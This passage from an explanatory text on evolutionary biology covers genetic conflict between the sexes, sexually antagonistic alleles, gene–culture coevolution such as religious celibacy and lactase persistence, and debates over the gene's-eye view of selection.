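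Baldwin-Brown, Wesolowski and colleagues (2026) reported a possible exception in *Signatures of sex ratio distortion in humans*. They searched records of 76,445 people in Utah and found one male line in which 60 of 89 children over seven generations were boys. They think a driving Y chromosome is the most likely explanation. However, this is one family picked out from a very large set of records. The result remains statistically significant after a correction, but that correction covers only lines with more than 75 recorded children, a cutoff they call arbitrary. In one of their comparisons with shuffled records, the result was borderline (p = 0.05). They had no DNA from the family, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

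Nobody knows how often suppression succeeds, partly because the cases biologists can detect are a biased sample. Once a driver has spread through the whole population, there is no other version of the gene left to displace, so its transmission looks normal. A fully suppressed driver is also undetectable in ordinary matings. Those that remain visible may be the ones that suppressors have failed to stop. According to *Ancient gene drives*, some drivers seem to have stayed at stable frequencies for hundreds of thousands of years, although biologists usually expect a driver either to take over quickly or to disappear.

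Leigh's argument also requires that a majority of genes share the same interests. In *Genetic dissent and individual compromise* (2014), Haig objects to Grafen's practice of treating the interests of the largest group of genes that share a pattern of inheritance as the individual's interests. When an individual interacts with relatives, imprinting and recombination split its genome into factions, and it may be that none predominates. Half of a pup's genes come from its mother and half from its father, and when θ is near one half, Scott and West's formula no longer predicts that distortion will be small.

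Scott and West could reply that most genes are not imprinted. Selection on those genes averages over the two parents, as in the last row of the milk table, and Gardner and Úbeda note that this average is the individual's inclusive-fitness optimum. The reply is strong if unimprinted genes can readily counteract imprinted ones, but *Igf2* and *Igf2r* have both stayed imprinted in mice. In Haig's view, an organism in such cases is better understood as an arbiter among competing interests, and the result may not be the best outcome for any of them.

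## Can one genome suit both sexes?

Even a gene with ordinary inheritance can help some of its carriers and harm others, because about half of its copies are in males and half in females. Biologists call an allele sexually antagonistic if it raises fitness in one sex and lowers it in the other. They use "sexual conflict" more broadly, for any case in which males and females have different reproductive interests.

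### Two best bodies, one gene pool

Apart from the Y chromosome and mitochondria, sons and daughters inherit their genes from the same pool, but the traits that suit them can differ. Larger female fruit flies lay more eggs, whereas a male's success depends mostly on how often he mates, which has no simple relationship with his size. An allele that makes both sexes larger may therefore help daughters and hinder sons.

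Suppose the best size is 8 units for males and 12 for females, and being one unit off reduces fitness by 1%, with the loss growing as the square of the error. If genes affect size identically in both sexes, selection settles at 10, where each sex is 4% below its maximum fitness. If errors reduce fitness three times as much in females as in males, selection settles closer to the female optimum, at 11, where males lose 9% and females lose 3%.

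In intralocus conflict, the same alleles have opposite effects on fitness in the two sexes. In interlocus conflict, males and females affect each other through different genes. For example, a gene active only in males may help them fertilize more eggs while harming their mates, and a gene active only in females may reduce the harm.

### When a sexually antagonistic allele spreads

Suppose a rare autosomal allele raises a male's fitness by 10% and lowers a female's by 6%. A copy leaves 1.10 copies on average when it is in a male and 0.94 when it is in a female. It is equally likely to be in either, so the average is 1.02 and the allele spreads. In general, a rare autosomal allele spreads if it raises fitness in one sex by a larger percentage than it lowers fitness in the other.

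Sex linkage changes how much selection in each sex affects an allele's spread. Two thirds of X chromosomes are in females, but a female with one copy of an X-linked allele may not show its effect.

| Location of the allele | Share of copies in males | Average effect while rare |
|---|---|---|
| Autosome | ½ | ½ × 10% − ½ × 6% = +2% |
| X, one copy is enough to harm a female | ⅓ | ⅓ × 10% − ⅔ × 6% = −0.7% |
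| X, only two copies harm a female | ⅓ | ⅓ × 10% = +3.3% |
| Y | All | +10% |

In the third row, even severe harm to females can't stop the allele from spreading at first, because almost no female has two copies. If two copies halved a female's fitness, the allele would still spread until its frequency reached about 9%.

On autosomes, an allele that helps one sex and harms the other usually either takes over or disappears. Suppose males with two copies of one allele are 10% less fit than males with two copies of its rival, females with two copies of the rival are the less fit ones, and individuals with one of each are exactly intermediate. Both alleles persist only if the reduction in female fitness is between about 9.1% and 11.1%. Theory therefore predicts little lasting variation of this kind unless selection is strong or each allele is dominant in the sex it helps.

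### Males that harm their mates

Conflict between loci doesn't require the two sexes to share a trait. Suppose that each female lays 100 eggs and mates with two males, who fertilize 50 each. A new type of male fertilizes 60% of his mate's eggs, but his seminal fluid harms her, so she lays only 90. He fathers 54 offspring, so his type spreads. Once all males are like him, each fathers 45 per mate. An allele that protects females from the harm but makes them lay three fewer eggs can then spread, because its carriers lay 97 eggs while other females lay 90. Both sexes end up with fewer offspring than at the start, even though every allele that spread gave its carriers more offspring than their competitors had.

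UC Santa Cruz's *Females and Males May Continually Coevolve in an Antagonistic Dance* (1996) describes an experiment in which the biologist William Rice let male fruit flies evolve for 41 generations while preventing females from evolving in response. In each generation, he mated about 800 males with about 600 females from a stock that didn't evolve with them. Rearranged chromosomes in the females ensured that sons inherited nearly all of their father's genome as a block, much as they would a Y chromosome.

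After 30 generations, the males' success at leaving sons had risen by 24%. They remated with females more often, and their sperm did better when the females had also mated with competitors. More of their mates died early, apparently because the males' seminal fluid had become more toxic. Rice expected that in nature females would evolve resistance, so it seems neither sex would gain much advantage.

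The result has two possible explanations, which Rice's design couldn't fully separate. The males may have adapted to females that couldn't adapt in return, or they may have improved because their genes no longer had to work in daughters. If the second is right, the evolved genomes should make poor females. Rice tested this in 1998 with only 44 females and got unclear results.

In *An Evolutionary Cost of Separate Genders Revealed by Male-Limited Evolution*, Prasad, Bedhomme and colleagues (2007) repeated the test on a larger scale. They passed genomes from father to son for 25 generations in four populations of about 1,000 males each, and kept four control populations in which selection acted on genomes in both sexes. They then put genomes from all eight populations into males and females. Compared with the controls, the evolved genomes raised male fitness by 15% and lowered female fitness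 by 10%. Flies of both sexes with the evolved genomes also grew more slowly and were about 3% lighter, which made them more like typical males.

This is strong evidence of conflict within loci, because all four populations changed in the same way, and chance or accumulated harmful mutations would be unlikely to improve males so much. The average over the two sexes did not change significantly, which is roughly what one would expect near a compromise, where a small step towards one sex's optimum helps that sex about as much as it harms the other.

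### The same genome in sons and daughters

A more direct way to look for conflict is to measure how well the same genome does in each sex. Chippindale, Gibson and Rice (2001), in *Negative genetic correlation for adult fitness between sexes reveals ontogenetic conflict*, cloned 40 sets of fruit-fly chromosomes and put each set into both males and females. Sets that made successful adult males tended to make unsuccessful adult females. For total fitness, which also includes survival to adulthood, the correlation disappeared. Alleles that help a larva survive probably help both sexes, which would offset the conflict between adults.

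Innocenti and Morrow (2010), in *The Sexually Antagonistic Genes of Drosophila melanogaster*, used the same approach with 100 genomes from the same laboratory stock. They measured males' success in fertilizing eggs and the number of offspring females produced, both against competitors. The correlation between male and female fitness was −0.52, with a 95% credible interval from −0.86 to −0.10. They then measured gene activity in five genomes that were good for males and bad for females, five with the opposite pattern and five average ones. For 1,478 RNA transcripts, about 8% of those they measured, the relationship between activity and fitness differed between the sexes. Higher activity was associated with fitter males for 817 of these transcripts and with fitter females for the other 661.

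These transcripts may not be the cause of the conflict. One antagonistic allele could change the activity of many other genes, and a sample of 15 genomes can't separate the cause from its consequences.

Later work on flies is less consistent. *Investigating the interaction between inter-locus and intra-locus sexual conflict* reports a significantly positive correlation between male and female fitness among 39 genomes from a population descended from the one that Chippindale and colleagues used. Wong also found, in a panel of fly lines, that most loci affected both sexes in the same direction. The panel had few candidate antagonistic loci, although these were more common on the X chromosome. However, the activity of many genes had opposite relationships with male and female fitness.

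A positive correlation between male and female fitness doesn't rule out conflict. Harmful mutations lower fitness in flies of both sexes, while sexually antagonistic alleles benefit one sex and harm the other, so the correlation depends on how much of each a population contains. It can change as selection removes harmful mutations, even if the conflict stays the same.

Few studies have measured this in the wild. Foerster, Coulson and colleagues (2007), in *Sexually antagonistic genetic variation for fitness in red deer*, used records from 1971 to 2005 of deer on the Scottish island of Rum, with a family tree of 3,559 animals. They measured fitness as each animal's yearly contribution to population growth through survival and reproduction. Fitter males had less fit daughters, though this comparison included only 33 fathers. The estimated genetic correlation between male and female fitness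 was −0.95, with a standard error of 0.42. For reproduction alone the estimate was −1.38, which is outside the possible range for a correlation and shows how imprecise the method is with this amount of data. They found no significant heritability for a simpler measure, the number of surviving offspring over a lifetime.

The deer data fit an effect of recessive X-linked alleles, because the pattern appeared between fathers and daughters but not between fathers and sons. Results from other wild and laboratory animals are mixed. Brommer, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2007), in *The Intersexual Genetic Correlation for Lifetime Fitness in the Wild*, estimated a correlation of −0.85 in collared flycatchers, but with a standard error of 0.6. *No Intra-Locus Sexual Conflict over Reproductive Fitness or Ageing in Field Crickets* reports a correlation of +0.64 between how much males call and how many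 eggs females lay. *Cross-sex genetic correlations for fitness and fitness components* notes that correlations between the sexes are typically much weaker for fitness than for most other traits, and sometimes negative. This suggests that conflict is common, even if few individual estimates are precise.

### Height and the search for antagonistic alleles in people

Height is the best-studied human example. According to *The evolution of sex differences in disease*, shorter women in Western societies have more children, while men of intermediate height have the most. *Genomic conflicts and sexual antagonism in human health* describes a study by Gert Stulp and colleagues that compared brothers with their sisters. Among short sibling pairs, the sisters had more children than the brothers, while among pairs of average height, the brothers had more. Because siblings share many of their genes, this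 suggests that the same alleles affect the number of children differently in each sex. The study doesn't show that height itself is the cause, and preferences about partners and family size vary between societies.

Different selection on men and women needn't produce genetic conflict. Bolund, Bouwhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Divergent selection on, but no genetic conflict over, female and male timing*, studied families in preindustrial Finland. They found that selection on when people started and stopped having children differed between the sexes, but saw no conflict over this timing in the genetic data.

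Researchers have compared men's and women's DNA to find individual alleles that affect survival differently in each sex. Autosomal alleles are equally common in the two sexes at conception, so a difference among adults could mean that an allele has such an effect. *Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations* explains that an early search reported hundreds of regions with these differences, but most turned out to be false positives. Some arose by chance, and others came from errors in reading DNA that affected one sex more than the other. For example, if a stretch of the Y chromosome closely resembles part of an autosome, software may assign the Y sequence to the autosome, so that men appear to carry an allele there that women lack. The X chromosome causes further bias because men have only one.

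Kasimatis, Abraham and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating human autosomal loci for sexually antagonistic viability selection*, compared allele frequencies between men and women in two large biobanks, which are collections of genetic and health data. They found no clear evidence of antagonistic selection at any single autosomal locus. Their study could detect differences in frequency as small as 0.8 percentage points. To produce that difference in an allele with a frequency of 50%, each copy would have to raise survival by about 1.6% in one sex and lower it by as much in the other. That would be a very large effect for one allele, so many weaker effects could have gone undetected.

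In *Polygenic signals of sex differences in selection in humans*, Ruzicka, Holman and Connallon (2022) combined weak signals from about a million variants in 249,021 UK Biobank participants. They also used the number of children that participants reported, which avoids the problem that different kinds of men and women may volunteer. No single variant passed their significance threshold. Among variants with opposite estimated effects on men's and women's number of children, the average signal was about 2% stronger than in shuffled data, compared with about 8% among variants with effects in the same direction. Antagonistic alleles therefore seem to exist in people, but the signal of selection in the same direction is stronger. In *An unbiased test reveals no enrichment of sexually antagonistic polymorphisms*, Ruzicka and Connallon (2022) found that antagonistic alleles are no more concentrated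 on the X chromosome than elsewhere.

Ming and Harpak (2026), in *Drivers of systemic male-female allele frequency divergence in humans*, found 12 genes with allele frequency differences between men and women in three databases, but only three remained after they corrected for gene length. In one of those three, the direction of the difference varied between databases. Ming and Harpak also list explanations for such differences that don't involve survival after conception, including biased participation and competition between X- and Y-carrying sperm.

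### Ways out of the compromise

Selection can remove a conflict within a locus by making the gene act differently in each sex. If the allele that helps males by 10% and harms females by 6% were silenced in females, its average effect would rise from +2% to +5%. Hormones often control genes in this way, which produces sexual dimorphism, a difference in form between the sexes.

Gene duplication can also resolve conflict between the sexes. If a gene has two copies at different places in the genome, one can specialize for males while the other keeps its old function. Fruit flies have testis-specific duplicates of several genes involved in energy production, and some biologists think this conflict explains them. Duplication takes longer than a change in a genetic switch because the right copy has to arise and then acquire its own pattern of activity.

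Alleles that help one sex can also accumulate near a gene that determines sex, where they are mostly carried by that sex. Prasad and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment in which Rice made two eye-colour markers act as a female-determining factor for 29 generations. Males that then inherited the DNA near the markers were less fit, as he had predicted. Later tests found no matching gain in female fitness, perhaps because too few helpful mutations had arisen. Imprinting can also reduce the conflict when offspring mainly express the gene copy from the parent of their own sex.

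It is uncertain how completely these changes resolve conflict. Innocenti and Morrow found that 91.5% of transcripts differed in activity between male and female flies, while the number of antagonistic transcripts was 8.5% of the number that differed. They concluded that differences in activity mostly reflect conflicts that selection has already resolved. But their method detects conflict only where genomes vary. If every fly had the same compromise allele, the gene would look free of conflict even though neither sex had its best version. In the experiment by Prasad and colleagues, size and growth shifted in the same direction in both sexes, and the difference between the sexes did not change significantly. The flies came from a stock that had lived under stable conditions for many generations, and their existing dimorphism had still not resolved the conflict.

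Shared genetics can slow the last steps of divergence between the sexes. *Amplification is the primary mode of gene-by-sex interaction in complex human traits* reports that variants affecting human traits mostly push men and women in the same direction, but by different amounts. Height depends on so many loci that separating the sexes completely would require many small changes. Some of these loci also affect other traits, which may be under different selection.

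### One average or two objectives?

When an allele has the same effect on a trait in both sexes, selection depends on an average of its effects on male and female fitness. If selection is weak and the gene is on an autosome, selection roughly increases the product of male and female fitness, each measured relative to others of the same sex. In the size example, this product is highest at 10, which is not the best size for either sex. Calling this two objectives would be misleading, because whether an allele that increases male fitness spreads also depends on its effect on females.

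The average can rise while the population produces fewer offspring. Suppose that the 10% male advantage comes entirely from taking matings from other males, and that the 6% female disadvantage comes from laying fewer eggs. When everyone carries the allele, the product of male and female fitness has risen by about 3% (1.10 × 0.94), but the allele no longer gives any male an advantage over the others, and the population lays 6% fewer eggs. The average also has different weights for X-linked genes, and females have no weight for Y-linked genes.

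When a gene acts in only one sex, the sexes no longer have to compromise over a shared trait. Selection can then favour alleles that benefit the sex in which they are active, even when they harm the other. In Rice's experiment and the egg example, the objectives of the two sexes conflict in this way. Sex-limited activity lets each sex evolve towards its own best body, but it also lets males evolve traits that harm females without their daughters developing those traits.

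## What does cultural inheritance add?

The genes discussed so far pass from parents to offspring, with rare exceptions. People also inherit languages, recipes, skills and religious beliefs, and they can learn these from anyone. A custom can therefore spread even if the people who follow it have fewer children than others.

### Two lines of inheritance

In the 1970s, E. O. Wilson and other sociobiologists tried to explain human behaviour with the models they used for other animals. According to Ramsey and De Block's *Is cultural fitness hopelessly confused?*, many anthropologists objected that people often don't promote their own reproduction, celibacy being an obvious example. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman (1981) and Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1985) responded by extending the biological models. In their "dual inheritance" theory, people inherit both genetically and culturally.

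Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman distinguished between learning cultural traits from parents, from other adults and from peers. *COVID-19 vaccination attitudes and uptake* uses this distinction to study how parents and peers influence vaccination.

Suppose followers of a custom have 30% fewer children than other people, all their children follow it too, and each follower persuades an average of 0.4 other people per generation. In a population that would otherwise stay the same size, each follower leaves 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 followers, so the custom grows by 10% per generation while it is rare. The number of copies of an allele with the same effect on fertility would fall by 30% per generation. After ten generations, the custom would have about 2.6 times as many followers as at the start, and the allele would have lost 97% of its copies.

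Recruits become harder to find as the custom spreads. If the number each follower recruits is proportional to the share of people who don't yet follow the custom, a follower persuades only 0.2 others on average once half the population follows it. Each follower then leaves 0.9 new followers, but the average person leaves only 0.85 successors, so the custom's share still grows. Starting from 1%, it reaches half the population in about 45 generations and eventually reaches nearly everyone, when each generation is 30% smaller than the last. The driving allele that made its carriers 30% less fertile had a similar effect.

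*Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution* describes a more detailed model by Fogarty and colleagues. In this model, a trait that lowers fertility but raises survival can spread to everyone by some of these routes.

### Monks and their brothers

Lifelong celibates have no children to teach, so celibacy lasts only if other people's children take it up. *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits* (Micheletti, Ge and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 530 households, with 268 living monks, in a population of Tibetan farmers and herders in western China. Families there often sent a son, rarely the eldest, to the local monastery. Men with a monk brother had 1.75 times as many children as men whose brothers were not monks, and men with a monk son had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as men without one. Micheletti and colleagues suggest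 that a monk's brothers face less competition for their parents' resources.

Hamilton's rule shows why it matters who makes the decision. Parents are equally related to all their sons, so they gain if a monk's brothers have more extra children than he gives up. The monk is twice as closely related to himself as to a full brother, so he gains only if his brothers have more than twice as many extra children as he gives up. In Micheletti and colleagues' model, selection favours making some sons celibate only if the parents decide. In this population, boys typically entered the monastery at between seven and ten years old.

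von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023), in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, objected that the benefit to brothers was too small. If a father has two sons and one becomes a monk, the other has 1.75 times the average number of children, but two lay sons would have twice the average between them. With three sons, the father does better by sending one to the monastery (3.5 against 3), but the government had limited families to three children since the late 1980s, so few had three sons. They also pointed out that the comparison of grandchildren included men with only one son, who were unlikely to have a monk in the family.

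Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models*, replied that younger brothers have fewer children than firstborns even if they don't become monks, an average of 0.45 compared with 1.08. Among firstborn men with one younger brother, those whose brother was a monk had 1.59 times as many children as those whose brother was not. By these figures, a father of two sons would have about 1.72 grandchildren through them if the younger became a monk and 1.53 if neither did. But the sample included men as young as about 17, so some of the younger brothers had probably not finished, or even started, having children.

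Among men with at least two sons, Micheletti and colleagues estimated that those with a monk son had 14% more grandchildren, but the confidence interval ran from 14% fewer to 51% more. They note that a population at equilibrium should show no gain, because parents would have sent sons to the monastery until the benefit disappeared. This is a fair point, but it makes the comparison a weak test of their theory. The absence of a clear loss is some evidence that the monk's brothers make up for the children he doesn't have.

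A comparison across cultures provides broader but uncertain evidence. Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace (2026), in *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices*, examined 352 societies and found evidence of religious celibacy in 51. It was more common in monogamous societies and where families passed on land. Monks were more common where the groom's family paid at marriage, and nuns where the bride's family did, as one would expect if parents were trying to avoid the expense. Many of the effects were weak, and ethnographers may not have recorded every case. Overall, a society's religion explained more of the variation in celibacy than its shared ancestry with other societies did, and most of the predicted patterns came from Buddhist and Christian societies. So family interests may affect how many people enter monasteries, but only where a religion has established them.

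### Milk and the lactase allele

Customs can also change which alleles spread. Genetic and cultural inheritance can influence each other, which biologists call gene–culture coevolution. The standard example is lactase persistence, the trait that the milk allele gives adults. Selection has favoured genetic variants for it in several populations in Eurasia and Africa, according to *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* (Stock and Wells, 2023).

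In the older account, dairying gave the lactase persistence allele its advantage. Itan, Powell and colleagues (2009), in *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe*, thought lactase persistence was unlikely to be useful without a supply of fresh milk. As more people became able to digest milk, the population would rely on it more, strengthening selection for the allele.

Evershed and colleagues (2022), in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*, tested this "virtuous circle" with 6,899 animal-fat residues from pottery at 554 sites and ancient DNA from more than 1,700 people. Europeans used milk widely from the beginning of farming, when almost nobody had the allele, which became common only around 2000 BC. A model in which selection was stronger where people used more milk explained the allele's rise no better than a model with constant selection. Simulations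 suggested that the method would have detected a link between milk use and selection had it existed.

The allele also seems to make little difference to people today. Among about 20,000 British participants without it, 92% mainly drank cow's milk, and in the wider sample the allele had no meaningful effect on mortality or number of children. Evershed and colleagues therefore propose that the allele mattered mainly in bad conditions. During a famine, people without it might have drunk fresh milk because they had nothing else, and the resulting diarrhoea can kill someone who is severely malnourished. Milk could also have made infections more dangerous for them by adding to fluid loss.

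They used population booms and busts as a proxy for famine and settlement density as a proxy for disease. The DNA data were 689 times more probable if selection varied with the famine proxy than if it was constant, and 284 times more probable if it varied with the disease proxy. This is good evidence against constant selection but only indirect evidence about famine and disease. Sunlight, which is relevant to an older theory about vitamin D and calcium, also fit the data better than constant selection, although it is closely correlated with latitude.

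Later work has made the history more complicated:

- *Timing.* *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* estimates that the allele began to spread about 6,000 years ago, with an advantage of around 2%. Many neighbouring variants began to rise earlier, so selection in that part of the genome may not have been only about milk.
- *South Asia.* Kerdoncuff, Marohn and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, a preprint, analysed about 8,000 genomes. In most groups, the share of ancestry from herders of the Eurasian steppe explained the allele's frequency without any need for selection. The exceptions were two herding peoples, the Toda and the Gujjar, in whom its frequency is above 60%. Their simulations showed that chance alone was very unlikely to produce this.
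- *Armenia.* Antonosyan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues (2026), in *Palaeoproteomic and genetic insights into millennial-scale dairy consumption in Armenia*, found milk proteins in ancient dental tartar from as early as the Middle Bronze Age. The allele's frequency is still only about 6–8% there, perhaps because Armenians ferment much of their milk into yoghurt and cheese, which contain less lactose. They also question some early finds of the allele elsewhere, including one from Ukraine that depends on a single DNA fragment.

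So dairying can make the allele advantageous, but another custom, fermenting the milk, can remove much of that advantage. A biologist who knew only that a population kept cows could not say how strongly selection would favour the allele.

### Do genes keep culture on a leash?

Wilson wrote in 1978 that genes hold culture on a leash, and he and Charles Lumsden developed the idea mathematically in 1981. In their view, people inherit biases, shaped by selection, that make some customs easier to learn than others. If a custom reduces its followers' fertility, selection should favour alleles that make people less likely to adopt it.

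This effect can be strong. Once everyone follows the custom in the worked example, an allele that made its carriers immune to persuasion would give them 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as many children as everyone else. It would spread quickly, much as suppressors spread against driving alleles. But such an allele would have to arise first, and it might also stop its carriers from learning useful things. A custom can also spread through a population within a single generation if recruitment is fast enough, while selection on genes needs many generations. Customs may therefore do a lot of harm before selection responds.

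### Cultural fitness

Other theorists think customs have their own fitness, which depends on how readily people adopt and keep them. Ramsey and De Block defend this idea against the objection that nobody knows what to count. They consider a T-shirt design that exists as drawings, computer files and thousands of shirts, most of them unsold. They propose counting the people who adopt the design, not the copies, as a botanist studying flower colour in foxgloves counts plants, not flowers. Critics also object that culture has no clear generations, and Ramsey and De Block reply that biologists often measure fitness per unit of time instead.

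A harder problem is that a custom's success depends on both how easily people learn it and how long they keep it. Suppose 60% of people who hear a catchy song learn it, but 70% of those who know it forget it before they next hear it. Suppose also that only 20% of people who don't yet have a difficult skill learn it on each occasion, but nobody forgets it.

| Occasions for learning | People who know the song | People who have the skill |
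|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 5 | 68% | 67% |
| 10 | 68% | 89% |

Pontus Strimling, Magnus Enquist and Kimmo Eriksson argued in 2009 that such effects can make a single index of cultural success impossible. In their example, one variant is as fit as each of two others, but those two are not equally fit. Ramsey and De Block reply that the same thing can happen in forests. Douglas fir may coexist with hemlock and also with spruce, even though one of those two would displace the other if they grew together without Douglas fir. Their reply defends the concept of cultural fitness well by showing that it has the same limits as biological fitness, but it doesn't provide a score that customs maximize in every setting.

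### Competing groups and imperfect copies

Richerson and colleagues argue that competition between groups with different customs helps explain why people cooperate with large numbers of non-relatives. This cultural group selection resembles multilevel selection in the example of the two groups of altruists, but groups can grow by attracting members or being imitated as well as by having more children. Culture can also keep groups different when people move between them, because newcomers often adopt local customs. If a group customarily punished non-altruists so severely that each lost more than the one offspring an altruist gives up, altruists would do better even within the group. We would then need to explain why people take the trouble to punish.

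Some researchers explain celibacy by arguing that a priest who gives up having a family shows that he believes what he teaches, which may help a religion and its cooperative norms spread. This explanation doesn't predict Šaffa and colleagues' finding that monks are more common where grooms' families pay for marriages, so the family explanation has some advantage. Both explanations could be true, because parents might send sons to monasteries that exist for other reasons.

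The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that selection is the right model for most cultural change. Selection needs reasonably faithful copying, but people usually reconstruct what they hear, using their own memories, habits and expectations. Their versions tend to drift towards certain forms, which Sperber calls attractors. Suppose everyone in a group starts out singing a difficult version of a tune. They all teach equally often, but 30% of those who learn the difficult version simplify it by mistake. After five rounds of teaching, only 17% would still sing the difficult version. In the Price equation, the selection term would be zero and the transmission term would account for all of the change.

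Ramsey and De Block count biases in transmission as part of cultural selection. This seems reasonable when learners choose between versions they have heard, but less so when they produce a new version without noticing. Which case is more common probably depends on what is being passed on, since people copy the wording of a prayer much more carefully than the plot of a joke.

### Do human motives answer to one process or two?

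In a 1989 lecture, the economist Reinhard Selten imagined an adaptationist who says that cultural evolution tends to maximize biological fitness, so nobody needs a separate concept of cultural fitness. On this view there is one process, and culture is a fast way for people to find behaviour that serves their genes. Micheletti and colleagues argue more cautiously that a behaviour can be both culturally transmitted and adaptive, provided that people can accept or reject it and respond to its payoffs.

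The payoffs people notice, such as income, comfort and respect, may not match their number of descendants. People who copy successful neighbours can pick up useful skills, but they can also copy whatever else those neighbours do. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* reports that the most cited cultural explanation of falling birth rates is that people imitate prestigious individuals who have small families.

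The worked example suggests that genetic and cultural selection are two processes, because the custom and its followers' genes have different scores. The custom spreads through both children and recruits, so its score is 1.1, while the genes spread only through children, so theirs is 0.7. The two processes still affect each other, since selection on genes shaped the ability to learn and customs change which alleles spread. A person's motives can come from both. A Tibetan monk may have inherited a general human desire for respect and learned from his teachers that devotion earns it. His vows help the monastery continue and may help spread his parents' genes through his brothers' children, but in Micheletti and colleagues' model they do not increase his own inclusive fitness.

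## Does counting by genes restore a single objective?

In every genetic conflict in the preceding sections, the winning allele leaves more copies than its rivals. This is true of a driving allele that makes its carriers less fertile, of an allele that helps sons more than it harms daughters, and of an allele that makes a chick grab food from its sibling. Organisms, sexes and groups may have conflicting interests, but selection could still have a single criterion if success is counted in gene copies.

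The promise of a single objective is a large part of the appeal of the gene's-eye view of evolution, which G. C. Williams set out in 1966 and Richard Dawkins popularized in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). As Ågren and Clark explain, the view distinguishes replicators (usually genes), which produce faithful copies of themselves, from vehicles (usually organisms), which interact with the environment. Supporters argue that only genes last long enough to benefit from adaptation, because every organism dies and every genotype breaks up. When Dawkins writes that genes are "trying" to increase their numbers, he means that the genes we see tend to be those whose effects increased their numbers.

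### Haig's strategic gene

Haig (2012), in *The Strategic Gene*, gives the most careful version of this view. He defines a gene's phenotype as the differences it makes compared with some alternative, and its environment as everything the alternatives share, including the rest of the genome and even the other allele at the same locus. This helps with frequency dependence. When Hawks become common, an allele for playing Hawk has a worse environment, but the criterion is still leaving more copies.

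Haig also separates a type of gene from its physical copies. Dawkins described the selfish gene as all the replicas of a piece of DNA throughout the world. On that definition, an allele carried by every member of a species should make them all kind to one another, which Haig says the theory doesn't predict. Haig's "strategic gene" is a smaller set, made up of the copies that cause an effect and the copies of the same type that replicate more because of it.

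The size of this set depends on how organisms live. When a single-celled alga divides and currents separate the daughters, each copy affects only its own replication, so the strategic gene is one copy in one cell. If fish larvae mix in the sea and later meet only unrelated fish, the strategic gene is all the copies in one body that descend from one copy in the fertilized egg. Copies in the muscles and brain affect how many copies the fish passes on.

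In a litter of mouse pups, a strategic gene can extend across several bodies, because a pup that burns fat also warms its littermates. At each locus, the pups' maternal genes come from only two copies, but their paternal genes can come from up to six if the litter has three unrelated fathers. A paternal gene therefore has fewer copies among the littermates it warms than a maternal gene does. Haig predicts that paternal genes should favour less heat production, and cites evidence that they do inhibit it. Relatedness measures how much of the benefit goes to other types, so inclusive fitness becomes a way of counting gene copies rather than a rival objective.

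Okasha (2020), in *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig*, calls Haig's strategic gene, a set of gene copies treated as one agent, a major step forward. Every new gene starts out rare, so its copies interact only within one body or among close relatives, which gives a principled way to decide which copies belong together. Gardner and Welch (2011), in *A formal theory of the selfish gene*, instead treat each physical copy as the agent, because they doubt that a diffuse cloud of copies can be a cause. They can therefore call a gene altruistic when it helps another copy of itself, an act Haig considers self-interest. So even supporters of the gene's-eye view disagree about what has the objective.

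The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith objects that genes in this sense have no clear boundaries and so can't be counted. Haig replies by distinguishing two counts. The number of genes on a chromosome is arbitrary, because recombination can separate stretches of DNA of any length. But selection changes only the number of copies of each variant at a particular site, which is not arbitrary. This seems to answer the objection.

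### Is "more copies" a target?

A more serious worry is that the criterion is a tautology. Haig treats an allele's fitness as one of its effects, measured by the change in its relative frequency, so the fitter allele becomes more common by definition.

Defenders can reply that claims made from the gene's-eye view could be false. Haig distinguishes a gene's functions, the effects that helped it to persist, from its side-effects. Calling an effect a function implies that selection eliminated variants that lacked it. He also describes a model in which birth weight is heritable and heavier babies survive better, yet birth weight doesn't evolve. Mothers in good conditions have heavier and healthier babies, but the genetic differences in weight don't affect survival. A biologist who looked only at the trait would expect babies to get heavier, while one who asked which alleles improved survival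 would not.

This shows that thinking about genes is useful, but the predictions come from facts about particular alleles, such as what they do and who their carriers live with. The idea that selection favours alleles that leave more copies doesn't specify where a population will end up, because allele fitness measures only how strongly selection favours an allele at the moment. When the sickle-cell population reaches equilibrium, both alleles have the same fitness, but this would be true at any equilibrium where both persisted, so equal fitness doesn't determine which one the population reaches.

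An allele's share of the gene pool doesn't rank outcomes either. The shares at a locus always add up to 100%, whichever alleles are spreading. An allele would have a share of 100% after replacing all the others at its locus, whether it cured a disease or caused one.

### Do alleles cause their own success?

Some biologists argue that attributing all selection to single genes is simplest, since allele fitnesses can represent every case. Sober and Lewontin reject this argument in *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection*. When heterozygotes are fittest, as with sickle-cell anaemia, a copy of the sickle-cell allele S helps its carrier if the other copy is the normal allele A and harms it if the other copy is also S. The fitness of S is an average over these two cases. In their view, selection acts on the genotypes, and the average is a by-product that causes nothing.

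In a population where everyone is AS, the survival rates from the first section mean that every S copy survives, so S has a fitness of 1. After one round of random mating, half of the S copies are in SS children, and the fitness of S falls to 0.6. The frequency of S is one half in both generations, so a biologist can't work out its fitness from its frequency alone and also needs to know how the copies are paired in individuals.

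Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher replied in 1988 by treating the other allele as part of the environment, as Haig does. An S copy protects against malaria in an environment that contains an A copy and causes anaemia in one that contains another S. In 1984, Sober had called averaging over contexts the "magic wand" of the gene's-eye view, because it works for any kind of selection. Haig agrees but considers this a strength. Genes interact in complicated ways within one body, but over many generations recombination puts each gene in many bodies, and the gene's average effect explains whether it lasts.

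The disagreement depends on whether a cause must have the same kind of effect in every context, which seems too strict a requirement. Dark colouring helped peppered moths in sooty woods and harmed them in clean ones, and few people would conclude that colour had no effect on survival. Sober and Lewontin still have a point, because an accurate average isn't necessarily the best explanation. To explain why S stops spreading at 20%, a biologist has to mention that SS children are ill.

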